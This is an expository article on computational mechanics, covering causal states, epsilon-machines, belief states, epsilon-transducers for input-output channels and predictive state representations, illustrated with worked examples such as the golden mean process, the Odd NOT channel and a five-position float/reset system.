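# Extending computational mechanics from passive prediction to acting agents

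## From predicting a sequence to acting on a world

Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about predicting random processes, which are sources that emit one symbol after another according to fixed probabilities. For any such source, the theory gives the minimum amount of information about the past, in bits, that an observer must keep to predict the future as well as possible. James Crutchfield, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, developed it with colleagues over several decades. They started from chaos theory, which had shown that even exact equations of motion allow forecasts only up to some horizon. Paul Riechers, who did his doctorate in Crutchfield's group, told Daniel Filan (2024) in episode 36 of the podcast *AXRP* that the name marks a contrast with statistical mechanics, which derives the properties of matter from how random its parts are. Computational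 mechanics also studies how a system carries information from its past to its future.

In computational mechanics, the observer predicts a sequence but doesn't act on it. Several groups now want to extend the theory to agents, which take in observations and choose actions that change what they observe next.

### What to keep of the past

Take everything a process has emitted up to now. Most of it is useless for prediction, because many different pasts lead to the same expectations. So sort the pasts into classes, with one rule:

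past 1 ~ past 2 exactly when P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2), for every possible future.

Each class is a *causal state*. An observer who knows which class the past belongs to can throw the past itself away and lose nothing. (The word "causal" can mislead. The definition uses only conditional probabilities, and nobody intervenes on anything.)

The rule compares whole futures, though a forecaster may care only about the next symbol. This makes little difference if the forecaster has to keep predicting. Suppose two pasts give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for the one after. A forecaster who merges them predicts the next symbol just as well but the one after less well, so predicting well at every step requires keeping them separate.

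The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. Two pasts in the same state give the same probabilities for every future, including those that begin with a 1, so they still share a state after a 1 arrives. The same is true for any other symbol. A model with this property is called *unifilar*. An observer who knows the current state of such a model can keep track of it using only each new symbol, without rereading earlier ones.

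The causal states and their transition probabilities make up the *epsilon-machine* of the process. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no other way of sorting pasts predicts better, that any other way that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory, and that the machine is unique. Uniqueness makes the construction attractive to physicists because it means there is one right answer to what the structure of a process is.

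The machine's *statistical complexity* is the entropy of the distribution over its causal states, which is the average number of bits about the past that an optimal predictor holds. Its *entropy rate* is the uncertainty per symbol that remains once the whole past is known. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) describes this as the randomness left after an observer has extracted every correlation with the past. For a unifilar model, the entropy rate is easy to compute because it is the uncertainty about the next symbol in each state, averaged over the states.

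The standard small example is the *golden mean process*. It emits 0s and 1s with no two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability; after a 0, it is always 1. (The name comes from counting. The number of allowed strings of length L runs 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and the ratio of neighbours approaches the golden mean.) Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states:

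- State A holds all pasts that end in 1. The next symbol is a fair coin toss.
- State B holds all pasts that end in 0. The next symbol is certain.

The process enters B from A half of the time and always leaves B at once, so it is in B half as often as in A. That gives probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The statistical complexity is the entropy of that split:

(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

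The entropy rate is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 of a bit per symbol, as Crutchfield and David Feldman report in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, print 0.918 for the entropy rate too by mistake, since their own formula gives 2/3.

Randomness and structure are separate quantities, as a few simple processes show.

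| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Golden mean process | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| Even process | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 |

A fair coin is as random as a binary source can be, and predicting it takes no memory. The even process, in the last row, emits 1s only in blocks of even length with 0s between them. It has the same two numbers as the golden mean process but a very different kind of memory. Someone who keeps only the last ten symbols, and sees ten 1s, cannot tell whether the length of the current block is so far odd or even, and any longer fixed window fails in the same way when it contains only 1s. Two causal states are enough, because the predictor needs only one bit for the parity of the current block, updated after each symbol. Causal states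 can therefore represent facts about the past that a fixed-length window of recent symbols may not contain.

A predictor may also need to store more information than the past shares with the future. In the golden mean process, past and future share only about 0.25 bits, but the predictor has to store 0.918 bits. A 1 can follow either state and always leaves the process in state A, so it doesn't reveal the previous state. Much of what the predictor stores therefore does not show up in later symbols, but the predictor still needs it because the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current state.

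### A state nobody sees

So far, each state has been a class of pasts. Modellers often start instead with a mechanism that has hidden states. A *hidden Markov model* consists of a set of hidden states and, for each symbol x, a table T(x) of probabilities. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The observer sees the symbols but not the states. An epsilon-machine is a special kind of hidden Markov model, and infinitely many other hidden Markov models generate the same process.

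An observer who knows the model but not the current state can hold a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything seen so far. Bayes' rule updates it. If η is the present belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the symbol that arrives, the new belief is

η′ = η T(x), divided by the sum of its entries.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. The process cycles through three hidden states, here called Zero, One and Random. Zero always emits 0, One always emits 1, and Random emits 0 or 1 with equal probability.

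An observer who starts watching partway through gives each state probability 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. Zero never emits a 1, One always does, and Random does half the time, so the symbol came from One with probability 2/3 and from Random with probability 1/3. The process has since moved on by one step, so the observer now gives Random probability 2/3 and Zero probability 1/3. If the second symbol is also a 1, only Random can have emitted it, and the observer knows that the process is now in Zero. If the second symbol is a 0, Random and Zero are equally likely to have emitted it, so the observer gives Zero and One probability 1/2 each and needs one more symbol to identify the state.

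Repeating the calculation for every possible string produces only seven distinct beliefs: the starting belief, three partly informed beliefs and three certainties. Each belief gives probabilities for the next symbol, and Bayes' rule determines the next belief from the current belief and that symbol. The beliefs are therefore the states of another hidden Markov model, called the *mixed-state presentation* of the process. This model is unifilar because each belief and symbol together lead to exactly one next belief. The causal states are the beliefs that keep recurring, after merging any that make the same predictions. In this example, they are the three certainties.

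Three of the seven beliefs give even odds for the next symbol: the starting belief, the one after 10 and the one after 01. Shai and colleagues stress that these are still different beliefs. The observer knows much less after 10 than after 01, when it knows that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0 and then a 1.

There are only seven beliefs because the original model was already unifilar. A nonunifilar model usually leads to far more. For example, suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and each state has two equally likely outcomes. From A, the process emits 1 and either stays or moves to B. From B, it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A. A 0 therefore tells the observer that the state is A. After n consecutive 1s, the probability of B is n/(n+1), giving 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so each 1 produces a new belief until the next 0. The generator stores only one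 bit, but a predictor has to count the 1s since the last 0. Barnett and Crutchfield, who study a version of this machine with inputs, put the process's statistical complexity at about 2.71 bits.

That gap is general. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, explain that a finite model without unifilarity typically has uncountably many belief states, and that the easy route to the entropy rate then fails. The formula behind that route averages, over the states, the uncertainty about which transition comes next. In a unifilar model the symbol settles the transition, so this is just the uncertainty about the symbol. Without unifilarity, several transitions out of a state can carry the same symbol. The formula then counts uncertainty about the next hidden state as well, and typically gives too high a figure. Predicting a mechanism can take far more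 memory than being the mechanism. (Shai and colleagues went on to find such belief states inside transformers, the neural networks behind current language models.)

"Belief" here means the distribution that an ideal observer would compute. The mathematics above does not determine whether a physical device holds beliefs, in this sense or a richer one.

### The loop between agent and environment

Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues recognized in 2010 that observing a system and controlling it are dual problems. An observer looks for measurements that would reveal the system's hidden state, while an engineer looks for inputs that would drive it into a desired state. The problems are dual because one can read the observer's measurements as the engineer's inputs. Crutchfield and colleagues worked out only the observer's problem and left control to this reinterpretation, which still assumes that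 someone has picked the desired state.

The usual model of an agent is a loop. At each step the agent sends the environment a symbol, its *action*, and the environment sends one back, the *observation*. The agent's *policy* gives the probabilities of the next action for each history of actions and observations. Each step also has a *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. For a thermostat, the observation is a temperature reading, the action is on or off, and the reward is closeness to the set point.

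The loop has no natural beginning. As Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, describe it, each side's actions are the other side's perceptions, and to write the exchange down as a sequence one has to decide who moves first. If the agent does, the probability of a whole exchange is a product over the steps t of two factors:

P(action at t | history) × P(observation at t | history, action at t).

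The left factor is the policy and the right factor is the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Manuel Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) treats the policy, the environment and the joint sequence they produce as three separate things to predict.

To see how this changes the passive theory, suppose the golden mean process has a button. While nobody presses it, the process runs as before. Pressing it after a 1 guarantees that the next symbol is 0. Pressing it after a 0 has no effect, and the next symbol is 1 as always.

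In the passive theory, a past determines the probabilities of the future. When an agent chooses the inputs, those probabilities also depend on what the agent will do. After a 1, for example, the chance of a 0 is 1/2 if the agent doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. Two pasts should therefore be grouped together only if they give the same probabilities of future outputs for every possible sequence of presses. The epsilon-transducer extends the passive theory directly by grouping joint pasts of inputs and outputs in this way. Data alone may not be enough to determine these probabilities. If the agent has never pressed the button, no record of the process, however long, contains the effect of pressing it.

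*Outputs feed back into later inputs.* Suppose the agent watches the symbols and presses the button whenever it has just seen two 1s in a row. The 0s now come two or three places apart. An outsider who records only the symbols and builds their epsilon-machine finds three causal states (the last symbol was 0; one 1 since the last 0; two 1s since), with probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The statistical complexity is about 1.52 bits and the entropy rate is 0.4 bits per symbol. The environment still depends only on its last symbol and the button, and the third state comes from the agent's policy. The outsider's machine predicts the symbols well, but only while the agent keeps that policy, so it would mislead anyone who took it for a model of the environment. Barnett and Crutchfield raise the same difficulty when they remark that statistics and machine learning usually assume that what the learner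 learns does not affect the data.

*Some outcomes are better than others.* An agent that never presses gets 0s a third of the time. Pressing after two 1s raises the share to two-fifths, and pressing after every 1 raises it to a half. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether 0s are good. Causal states, entropy rate and statistical complexity can't settle this because they are calculated from probabilities alone. Decision theory adds a separate reward to specify which outcomes are better.

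The three additions differ in difficulty. Conditioning on inputs naturally generalises the original definition, and feedback mostly requires keeping track of which factor of the product one is modelling, but a ranking of outcomes is new to the framework.

### Who wants the extension

Complexity scientists want to extend computational mechanics to acting agents because most of the systems they care about act. Barnett and Crutchfield close their 2014 paper with the perception-action cycle, in which a system models its input, uses the model to make a decision, and so changes the input. They call it one of the most vexing problems of the day and propose to represent it as two epsilon-transducers, each taking the other's output as input. Progress from that proposal has been slow in places. In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) begin with flocking birds, bacteria that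 survive by acting on what they extract from their surroundings, and the prospect of adaptive software agents spread over global networks. But they state explicitly that the agent they analyse has a fixed model of its environment and takes no actions, and they leave action to sequels.

Reinforcement-learning theorists study how an agent can learn a good policy from rewards. Their framework has included actions and rewards from the beginning, but they have trouble defining state. A robot's history grows with every step, and its policy cannot depend on all of it, so the designer must decide what to keep. Computational mechanics derives the smallest sufficient summary of the past and proves it unique, which makes it an obvious theory to borrow if its results still hold when the goal is to choose actions rather than predict.

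The third group works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Adam Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, on the idea that computational mechanics can explain what goes on inside neural networks. The theory is attractive because developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and computational mechanics is a decades-old mathematical theory of optimal prediction that does not depend on how the predictor is built. The projects in Simplex's progress report (Simplex, 2025) still concern networks that learn to predict. But Shai told Filan that he would like to use transducers to say what it means, in terms of internal states, for an agent to understand some structure in the world, and what it means for an agent to contain a model of itself.

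Prediction arguably already goes a long way in that direction. Riechers illustrates this with a fox and a mouse. The mouse may follow simple rules, but the fox has to predict the mouse, which is harder than behaving like one. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts people well needs more internal structure than it would need to imitate a person. If such a network must track what the people in its data believe and want, then a theory of prediction can cover beliefs and wants, at least as things to be predicted.

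In the same interview, Filan objected that the theory just described to him was about inference, while the important thing about AI is that it acts on the world and changes it. He asked whether extending the theory to two systems that influence each other was enough, or whether something more was needed. Riechers called the existing work on agents preliminary.

The button example sharpens the worry. Suppose one agent likes 0s and another likes 1s. Both may have the same perfect model of the process, with the same causal states and, after any history, the same beliefs. Yet the first will press after every 1, and the second will never press, since a press can only replace a possible 1 with a certain 0. A complete account of their predictions therefore omits their preferences, which are the only difference between them. One might hope to recover the liking for 0s from the first agent's pressing,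 since a policy is also a set of conditional probabilities and so has causal states of its own. A sceptic can accept that the policy has causal states and still ask where the liking appears in a table of probabilities for pressing a button.

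## The epsilon-transducer: the smallest exact predictor of outputs from inputs

An agent that watches the golden mean process and sometimes presses the button follows a table that gives the probability of a press now for every record of symbols and presses so far. The process follows a similar table that gives probabilities for the next symbol. Barnett and Crutchfield describe both with a *channel*, a rule that gives a probability distribution over output sequences for every input sequence. For the agent, the symbols are the inputs and the presses are the outputs, and for the process these roles are reversed. As in the passive theory, they aim to find how little of the past an observer must keep to predict the outputs as well as possible.

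### What counts as a channel

Textbook information theory mostly deals with memoryless channels, in which each output depends only on the current input. Barnett and Crutchfield let an output depend on inputs and outputs from arbitrarily long ago, and their input sequences have no first or last symbol. They do impose two main restrictions.

A channel must be *stationary*, meaning that the way it responds to inputs doesn't change over time. If the whole input sequence arrives three steps later, the output probabilities also shift three steps later and otherwise stay the same.

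The channel must also be *causal*, meaning that its outputs up to any moment don't depend on inputs after that moment. ("Causal state" uses the word in a different sense.) An agent always meets this condition, since it can't react to inputs it hasn't yet received. The condition can fail when the data have no natural order in time. Barnett and Crutchfield give the example of a row of magnetic spins that a researcher reads from left to right as if it were a time series. If a channel's outputs depend on inputs no more than a fixed number of steps ahead, delaying the outputs by that number makes the channel causal but requires extra memory.

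### Sorting joint pasts

The past now consists of an input sequence and an output sequence side by side. Barnett and Crutchfield sort these joint pasts with a rule that differs from the passive one in a single condition:

past 1 ~ past 2 exactly when P(future outputs | future inputs, past 1) = P(future outputs | future inputs, past 2), for every possible sequence of future inputs.

The classes are the channel's causal states. The future inputs stand behind the bar, so the rule does not require anyone to predict them. (Reinforcement-learning researchers reached nearly the same states through predictive state representations, which describe a situation by what the possible actions would show.)

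The current state, the input and the output together determine the next state. To see why, take two pasts in the same class and suppose that each continues with input x and output y. For either past,

P(y, then later outputs | x, then later inputs) = P(y | x) × P(later outputs | later inputs, the past extended by x and y).

The left side is the same for both pasts because they are in the same class. The first factor on the right is also the same, and by causality it doesn't depend on the later inputs. So the last factor must be the same too, unless y has probability zero and never occurs. The two extended pasts are therefore in the same class, which means the model is unifilar.

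The dynamics can therefore be written as a set of matrices, with one matrix T(y|x) for each pair of input x and output y. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a channel in state i, on receiving x, emits y and moves to state j. The inputs, outputs, causal states and matrices make up the *epsilon-transducer*. Multiplying a row vector of initial state probabilities by the matrices for the successive input-output pairs, then summing the entries of the result, gives the probability of the output string given the input string.

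### The Odd NOT channel

One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, the *Odd NOT channel*, reads and writes 0s and 1s. It keeps track of whether the number of 1s in its input since the last 0 is even or odd. If the number is even, it copies the current input. If it is odd, it outputs the opposite symbol. The channel has two causal states:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
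| Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | 1 | Even |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | Even |

Starting from Even, the input 11010 produces the output 10011. Two states are necessary because a 0 gets a different response in each, and sufficient because the rule uses nothing about the past except the parity. Each of the four matrices has a single nonzero entry. For instance, T(1|0) has a 1 in the row for Odd and the column for Even.

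In the passive theory, a process's memory is measured by the entropy of the long-run distribution over its causal states. A channel's memory can't be measured this way without specifying its input, because the channel has no such distribution until something drives it, and different inputs lead to different distributions.

| Input | Time in Even | Time in Odd | Stored information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
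| All 0s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.918 |
| All 1s | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

If every input is 0, the channel stays in Even and needs no memory. If the inputs are fair coin flips, the channel moves from Even to Odd with probability 1/2 and always returns on the next step, the same transition probabilities as in the golden mean process. If every input is 1, it alternates between the two states. More generally, if each input is independently 1 with probability p, the channel spends a fraction p/(1 + p) of its time in Odd.

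In the last row of the table, the state can't be found by counting from the last 0, because the input has always been 1. The outputs identify it instead, since the channel is in Odd after an output of 1 and in Even after an output of 0. Barnett and Crutchfield say that such pasts typically have probability zero, but with this input they have probability one. They reach one bit with the input 0101…, which also makes the states alternate and avoids this problem.

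So the same device stores anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, depending on its input. Barnett and Crutchfield define the *input-dependent statistical complexity* C_X as the entropy of the state distribution that input process X produces. To describe the channel with a single number, they define the *channel complexity* as the least upper bound of C_X over all input processes. For Odd NOT this is 1 bit. The channel complexity is at most the logarithm of the number of states, but it can be lower. For example, a channel that ignores its input and emits the golden mean process has two states and stores 0.918 bits for every input.

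*How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) applies these definitions to agents by treating an agent's strategy as a channel. The simplest agent in the paper watches a coin and announces whether each toss matches the toss two steps earlier. If the coin is fair, the agent needs two bits of memory. If the coin always lands heads, the agent needs none, and an observer could not tell it from one that says "match" without looking. Any claim that one agent is more complex than another must therefore specify either the inputs or that it concerns the worst case.

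### Memory is not the length of the record

The output settled the parity in the all-1s case, and for Odd NOT the last input-output pair always does. The pair (1, 1) means Odd, and every other pair means Even. Someone who sees only the inputs, or only the outputs, may have to look back indefinitely to determine the parity.

This shortcut fails for the *Odd Random channel*, which has the same two states and the same rule for moving between them, but outputs a random bit in Odd instead of the opposite symbol. The pair (1, 1) can arise in either state, because the channel copies the 1 in Even and may output a 1 by chance in Odd. The previous pair may help identify the state, but if it is also (1, 1), we have to look further back, as far as the most recent 0 in either sequence. Runs of (1, 1) can have any length, so no fixed window of history is always enough to identify the state.

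Yet, as with the even process, one updated bit of memory is enough, and the channel stores no more than Odd NOT does for the same input. Engineers often build agents that act on their last k observations. Increasing k makes failures rarer, but some remain however large k is, and a small recurrent memory would eliminate them.

### Why no exact predictor is smaller

Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict as well as possible, that they do so with the least memory, and that no other grouping of pasts does both.

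The first result holds because any summary of the past is a function of the past, and a function of some data can't contain more information about the future than the data do. So no summary can predict better than the full record. The causal states predict as well as the full record, because each state gives the same output probabilities as every past it contains.

For the second, suppose that a rival summary merges pasts from two different causal states. For some future input, the output distributions after those pasts differ, and the rival can give only an average of the two. Averaging different distributions adds uncertainty, so the rival predicts worse than the full record. A rival that predicts as well as the full record must therefore keep the causal states apart, although it may divide them further. Its state then determines the causal state, so it stores at least as much information.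 The argument requires rivals to predict well for *every* future input. If Odd NOT will only ever receive 0s, for example, a machine that always outputs 0 can replace it.

The causal states are also unique. If the rival stores exactly as much information as the causal states for every input process, it holds no information beyond the causal state, so the causal state also determines the rival's state. The two groupings are then the same, except perhaps for pasts of probability zero.

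These proofs measure memory by Shannon entropy, which is an average. *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025) gives the stronger result that the epsilon-transducer minimises every Rényi entropy. The Rényi entropies include the Shannon entropy and the logarithm of the number of states, so the epsilon-transducer also has the fewest states among unifilar models with classical memory.

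The proviso about classical memory matters because quantum memory can sometimes be smaller. *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (Elliott, Gu and colleagues, 2021) designs agents that store causal states as quantum states, which may partly overlap. Such an agent can follow the same strategy with less memory if it has two causal states that no string of inputs would distinguish with certainty. Odd NOT offers no saving, since a single input of 0 distinguishes its states. For other strategies, the saving can differ enough to reverse their ranking by memory use. Kechrimparis and colleagues give pairs in which one strategy needs more classical memory and the other needs more quantum memory. The case for treating the epsilon-transducer as a measure of a strategy's intrinsic complexity is therefore weaker than its uniqueness theorem suggests.

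### The transducer and the machine of the joint process

Once an input process drives the channel, inputs and outputs together form an ordinary process whose symbols are input-output pairs. This joint process has its own epsilon-machine, which is easy to confuse with the epsilon-transducer. The transducer predicts only the outputs, for any input, whereas the epsilon-machine also predicts the inputs and applies only to the input process that actually occurs.

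The transducer can be smaller or larger than the joint machine. A channel that copies its input needs no memory, so its transducer has one state. If its input is the golden mean process, the joint machine needs two states and 0.918 bits of memory, all of it to predict the input. The transducer for the Odd NOT channel has two states, but when the channel is fed only 0s, the joint process repeats (0, 0) endlessly and its machine has just one state.

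Looking at the outputs alone is worse than either. When Odd NOT's inputs are fair coin flips, its outputs are too, because in each state the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before. Someone who recorded only the outputs would compute a statistical complexity of zero, even though the channel stores 0.918 bits, because all of its structure lies in how outputs depend on inputs.

### When a small channel needs infinitely many states

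Some simple channels have infinitely many causal states. One example is Barnett and Crutchfield's *Simple Nonunifilar Channel*, which has the same two hidden states as the passive process whose predictor had to count 1s. The channel copies its input where that process emits a 1 and flips it where the process emits a 0.

An observer therefore has to count the copies since the last flip, and each count is a separate causal state. The inputs don't affect the movement between states, so the stored information is the same 2.71 bits for every input.

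Barnett and Crutchfield say that the two-state model, at one bit, would *underestimate* the channel's complexity. That is right for an observer, who must do the counting, but an agent with just these two states and an internal source of randomness can behave exactly as the channel specifies while storing one bit. The epsilon-transducer is the smallest model whose memory is a function of the visible past. An agent may be smaller if its memory changes at random in ways that can't be seen from outside. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) therefore limits the minimality claim to unifilar agents and acknowledges classical alternatives with random memory updates. So a high statistical complexity is weak evidence that an agent has a large memory. Kechrimparis and colleagues derive a lower bound on memory that holds for any agent, classical or quantum. This bound is a channel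 version of the information that past and future share, and it is generally lower than the statistical complexity.

The states in the example are countable, but a typical nonunifilar process without inputs has uncountably many, so its statistical complexity is infinite. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) therefore replaces statistical complexity with a fractal dimension, which measures how fast the required memory grows as one distinguishes the states more finely.

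Even without hidden randomness, a deterministic agent can need infinitely many states. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, shows that a finite deterministic machine can implement a step-by-step behaviour exactly when the behaviour sorts pasts into finitely many classes. One of its examples outputs a 1 whenever the number of 1s seen so far is a perfect square. The gaps between squares keep growing, so any two counts lead to different outputs on a long enough run of 1s, and an agent has to remember the exact count. A programmer could write this rule in one line, which illustrates how little statistical complexity has to do with the length of a description.

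### How well real agents fit

Stationarity is the hardest assumption to defend. For example, an agent might count heads and tails from the moment someone switches it on, and bet accordingly. We can still group its pasts by their consequences, and the classes correspond to the counts. But the total count only grows, so the agent never returns to a state. It therefore has no long-run distribution over states, and C_X is undefined. A learner that steadily forgets old evidence fits this assumption better, because its response can depend on recent history without depending on when it occurs. Elliott and colleagues assume that strategies don't change over time.

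The equivalence relation still holds without this assumption, but the measure of size is lost. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) define a transducer that begins at a definite moment. It consists of a probability distribution for the first output and, for each possible output and each input that may follow, another transducer that describes the behaviour from then on. These successor transducers play the role of causal states. Virgo showed in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (2023) that all such behaviours together form the states of one universal unifilar machine. McGregor and colleagues are generally not concerned with minimal models, and they remark that it isn't clear what stationarity would mean in their framework.

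Barnett and Crutchfield also explicitly consider only channels that have a response to every input sequence. This is reasonable for an electronic device, because an engineer can apply any signal, but an animal or a program in regular use will never receive many of the possible sequences. Two pasts may then belong to different causal states only because the agent would respond differently to an input that its surroundings never produce. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* deals with this by sending every such input to a failure state, which can make an infinite model finite.

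Two pasts also share a causal state only if their predictions are exactly equal. If an agent presses a button with probability 0.500 after one past and 0.501 after another, the pasts belong to different causal states, although telling them apart would take about two million observations of each. Elliott and colleagues point out that an agent whose best strategy depends on a continuous quantity, such as elapsed time, needs unlimited memory to follow that strategy exactly. The usual remedy is to round the quantity to n binary digits. A classical agent's memory then grows in proportion to n, so the number of bits mostly reflects the chosen precision. Exact equality is harmless in a theorem, but a complexity value measured for an agent means little unless the tolerance is also reported.

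### Records, experiments and loops

To find an agent's transducer, one has to observe the agent while something supplies its inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield note that such data are a sample of the joint process of inputs and outputs, and that one can derive the transducer from this process if the input process meets certain requirements. They leave the algorithms to later papers. Unifilarity should make the model about as easy to estimate as a Markov chain, because each record then traces a single path from a given starting state.

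Their own examples show that an input can leave part of a channel untested. When Odd NOT receives the even process, in which 1s come only in blocks of even length, it outputs the golden mean process with 0s and 1s exchanged. No 0 ever arrives while the channel is in Odd, because that would end a block at an odd length. The record therefore doesn't show the third row of the channel's table, which gives the output for a 0 in Odd. A different channel that outputs 0 there, or a random bit with any bias, would always produce the same record. Barnett and Crutchfield remark that infinitely many channels turn the even process into this output. An experimenter who controls the input can test the missing case by sending a 0, a single 1 and another 0.

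A passive record may also leave open which variable is the input. Barnett and Crutchfield suggest building a transducer for each way of dividing the joint symbols into input and output, then choosing among them by simplicity or prior knowledge. In some cases the choice has to come from outside the data, because a channel that copies its input, for example, looks the same in both directions. Their discussion of "inference versus experimentation" concerns a related problem. All data pass through a measuring instrument, so a model of the data describes the instrument and the system together. They ask whether such a model can be split into a smaller machine for the system and a transducer for the instrument, but leave the question open.

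In the loop of two transducers that they propose for the perception-action cycle, one transducer turns sensory input into a model and the model into a decision. Their convention allows an output to depend on the input at the same moment, which can cause a contradiction when the two are connected. If one immediately copies its input and the other immediately reverses it, the two symbols must be both equal and different. At least one side therefore has to respond with a delay, and *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* includes this delay by treating each observation as the input to the agent's next action. The definition of a channel then still applies inside the loop, because causality allows one to multiply the response probabilities step by step. Elliott and colleagues let the inputs come from another agent that reacts to the first, and define a measure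 of the memory required in that case.

Barnett and Crutchfield contrast their proposal with control theory, which they describe as concerned with driving a given system into given states, not with building models along the way. Two coupled transducers allow for an agent that builds a model, but their definition includes neither target states nor a substitute for them.

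## Predictive state representations: state as predictions of what actions would show

An epsilon-transducer stores the class to which the past belongs, and every prediction follows from that class. An agent could instead store a few of the predictions themselves and compute the rest from them. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) proposed this for reinforcement learning, where there were then two main ways to represent a system's state. The first keeps the last k actions and observations, and fails when predictions depend on anything older. The second assumes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a hidden Markov model in which the agent's actions influence the transitions, usually with a reward for each pair of hidden state and action. A POMDP can carry information forward indefinitely, but someone has to propose the hidden states, and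 the learning algorithms of the time worked well only when the starting guess was already roughly right.

A *predictive state representation* (PSR) describes an agent's present situation by predictions of what it would observe if it took certain actions, rather than by hidden states. For example, one prediction might be how likely the agent is to hit a wall if it takes two steps forward. Littman and colleagues call such a sequence of actions and observations a *test*. The prediction for a test is the probability of its observations occurring in order if the agent takes the test's actions in order, whether or not the agent intends to take them. The predictions for all possible tests would cover everything the agent could learn about its situation by acting and observing.

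### Histories in rows, tests in columns

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) puts all these predictions into one infinite table, the *system-dynamics matrix*. It has a row for each history of actions and observations and a column for each test, and each entry is the probability p(test | history). Singh and colleagues regard the matrix as the system itself, not as a model of it. They assume only discrete time and finitely many actions and observations. Histories start at a first moment and the system's responses may change over time, so the theory does not require the stationarity that causes trouble for the epsilon-transducer.

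Two histories share a causal state exactly when their rows are identical, because they then give the same predictions for every experiment. The number of *different* rows is therefore the number of causal states. Singh and colleagues instead use the rank of the matrix, which they call the *linear dimension* of the system. This is the largest number of rows one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. It can't exceed the number of different rows, but it can be much smaller. The Simple Nonunifilar Channel, for instance, has infinitely many causal states, but its linear dimension is only 2 because every row is a weighted average of two lists of predictions, one for each hidden state.

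A matrix of rank k also has k independent columns from which all the others follow. The tests at the head of those columns are *core tests*. Write p(Q | h) for their k predictions after history h. Every test t then has a fixed list of k weights, m(t), such that

p(t | h) = p(Q | h) · m(t), for every history h,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The k predictions are a complete state, since all other predictions follow from them. To update them after the agent takes action a and sees observation o, apply the same rule twice. The new prediction for a core test q is

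p(q | h, a, o) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h) = [p(Q | h) · m(aoq)] / [p(Q | h) · m(ao)],

where aoq is the longer test that begins with a and o and continues with q. Bayes' rule for belief states has the same form, but in a PSR the weights may be negative.

### Five numbers, infinitely many causal states

Littman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system that has five positions in a row. The action *float* moves it one place left or right with equal probability, except that a move past either end leaves it where it is. Float always shows 0. The action *reset* sends the system to the right-hand end, and shows 1 if it was already there and 0 otherwise.

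Just after a reset, the system is at the right-hand end, so another reset would certainly show 1. After one float, the system is equally likely to be still there or one place to the left. After two floats, the probabilities from right to left are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. After three they are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and after four they are 3/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16. The chance that a reset shows 1 is therefore 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375 after zero to four floats. It is 0.3125 after five and six floats, and falls towards 0.2, the value at which all five positions are equally likely.

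Singh and colleagues use five core tests: float zero, one, two, three or four times, then reset and see a 1. The predictions for these tests are the next five terms of that series.

| Floats since last reset | Reset now | 1 float, then reset | 2 floats, then reset | 3 floats, then reset | 4 floats, then reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
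| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.273 |

A float shifts the row one place to the left and adds one new number at the end. If the old row is p0, p1, p2, p3, p4, the new number is

p5 = p4 + 0.75 p3 − 0.75 p2 − 0.0625 p1 + 0.0625 p0.

For the top row this gives 0.3125, as it should. A reset brings back the top row, whatever it shows. The probability that a float will show 0, which is always 1, is also a weighted sum of the five numbers, p0 − 12 p2 + 16 p4. These five numbers are therefore enough to compute the prediction for every possible experiment, using only multiplication and addition.

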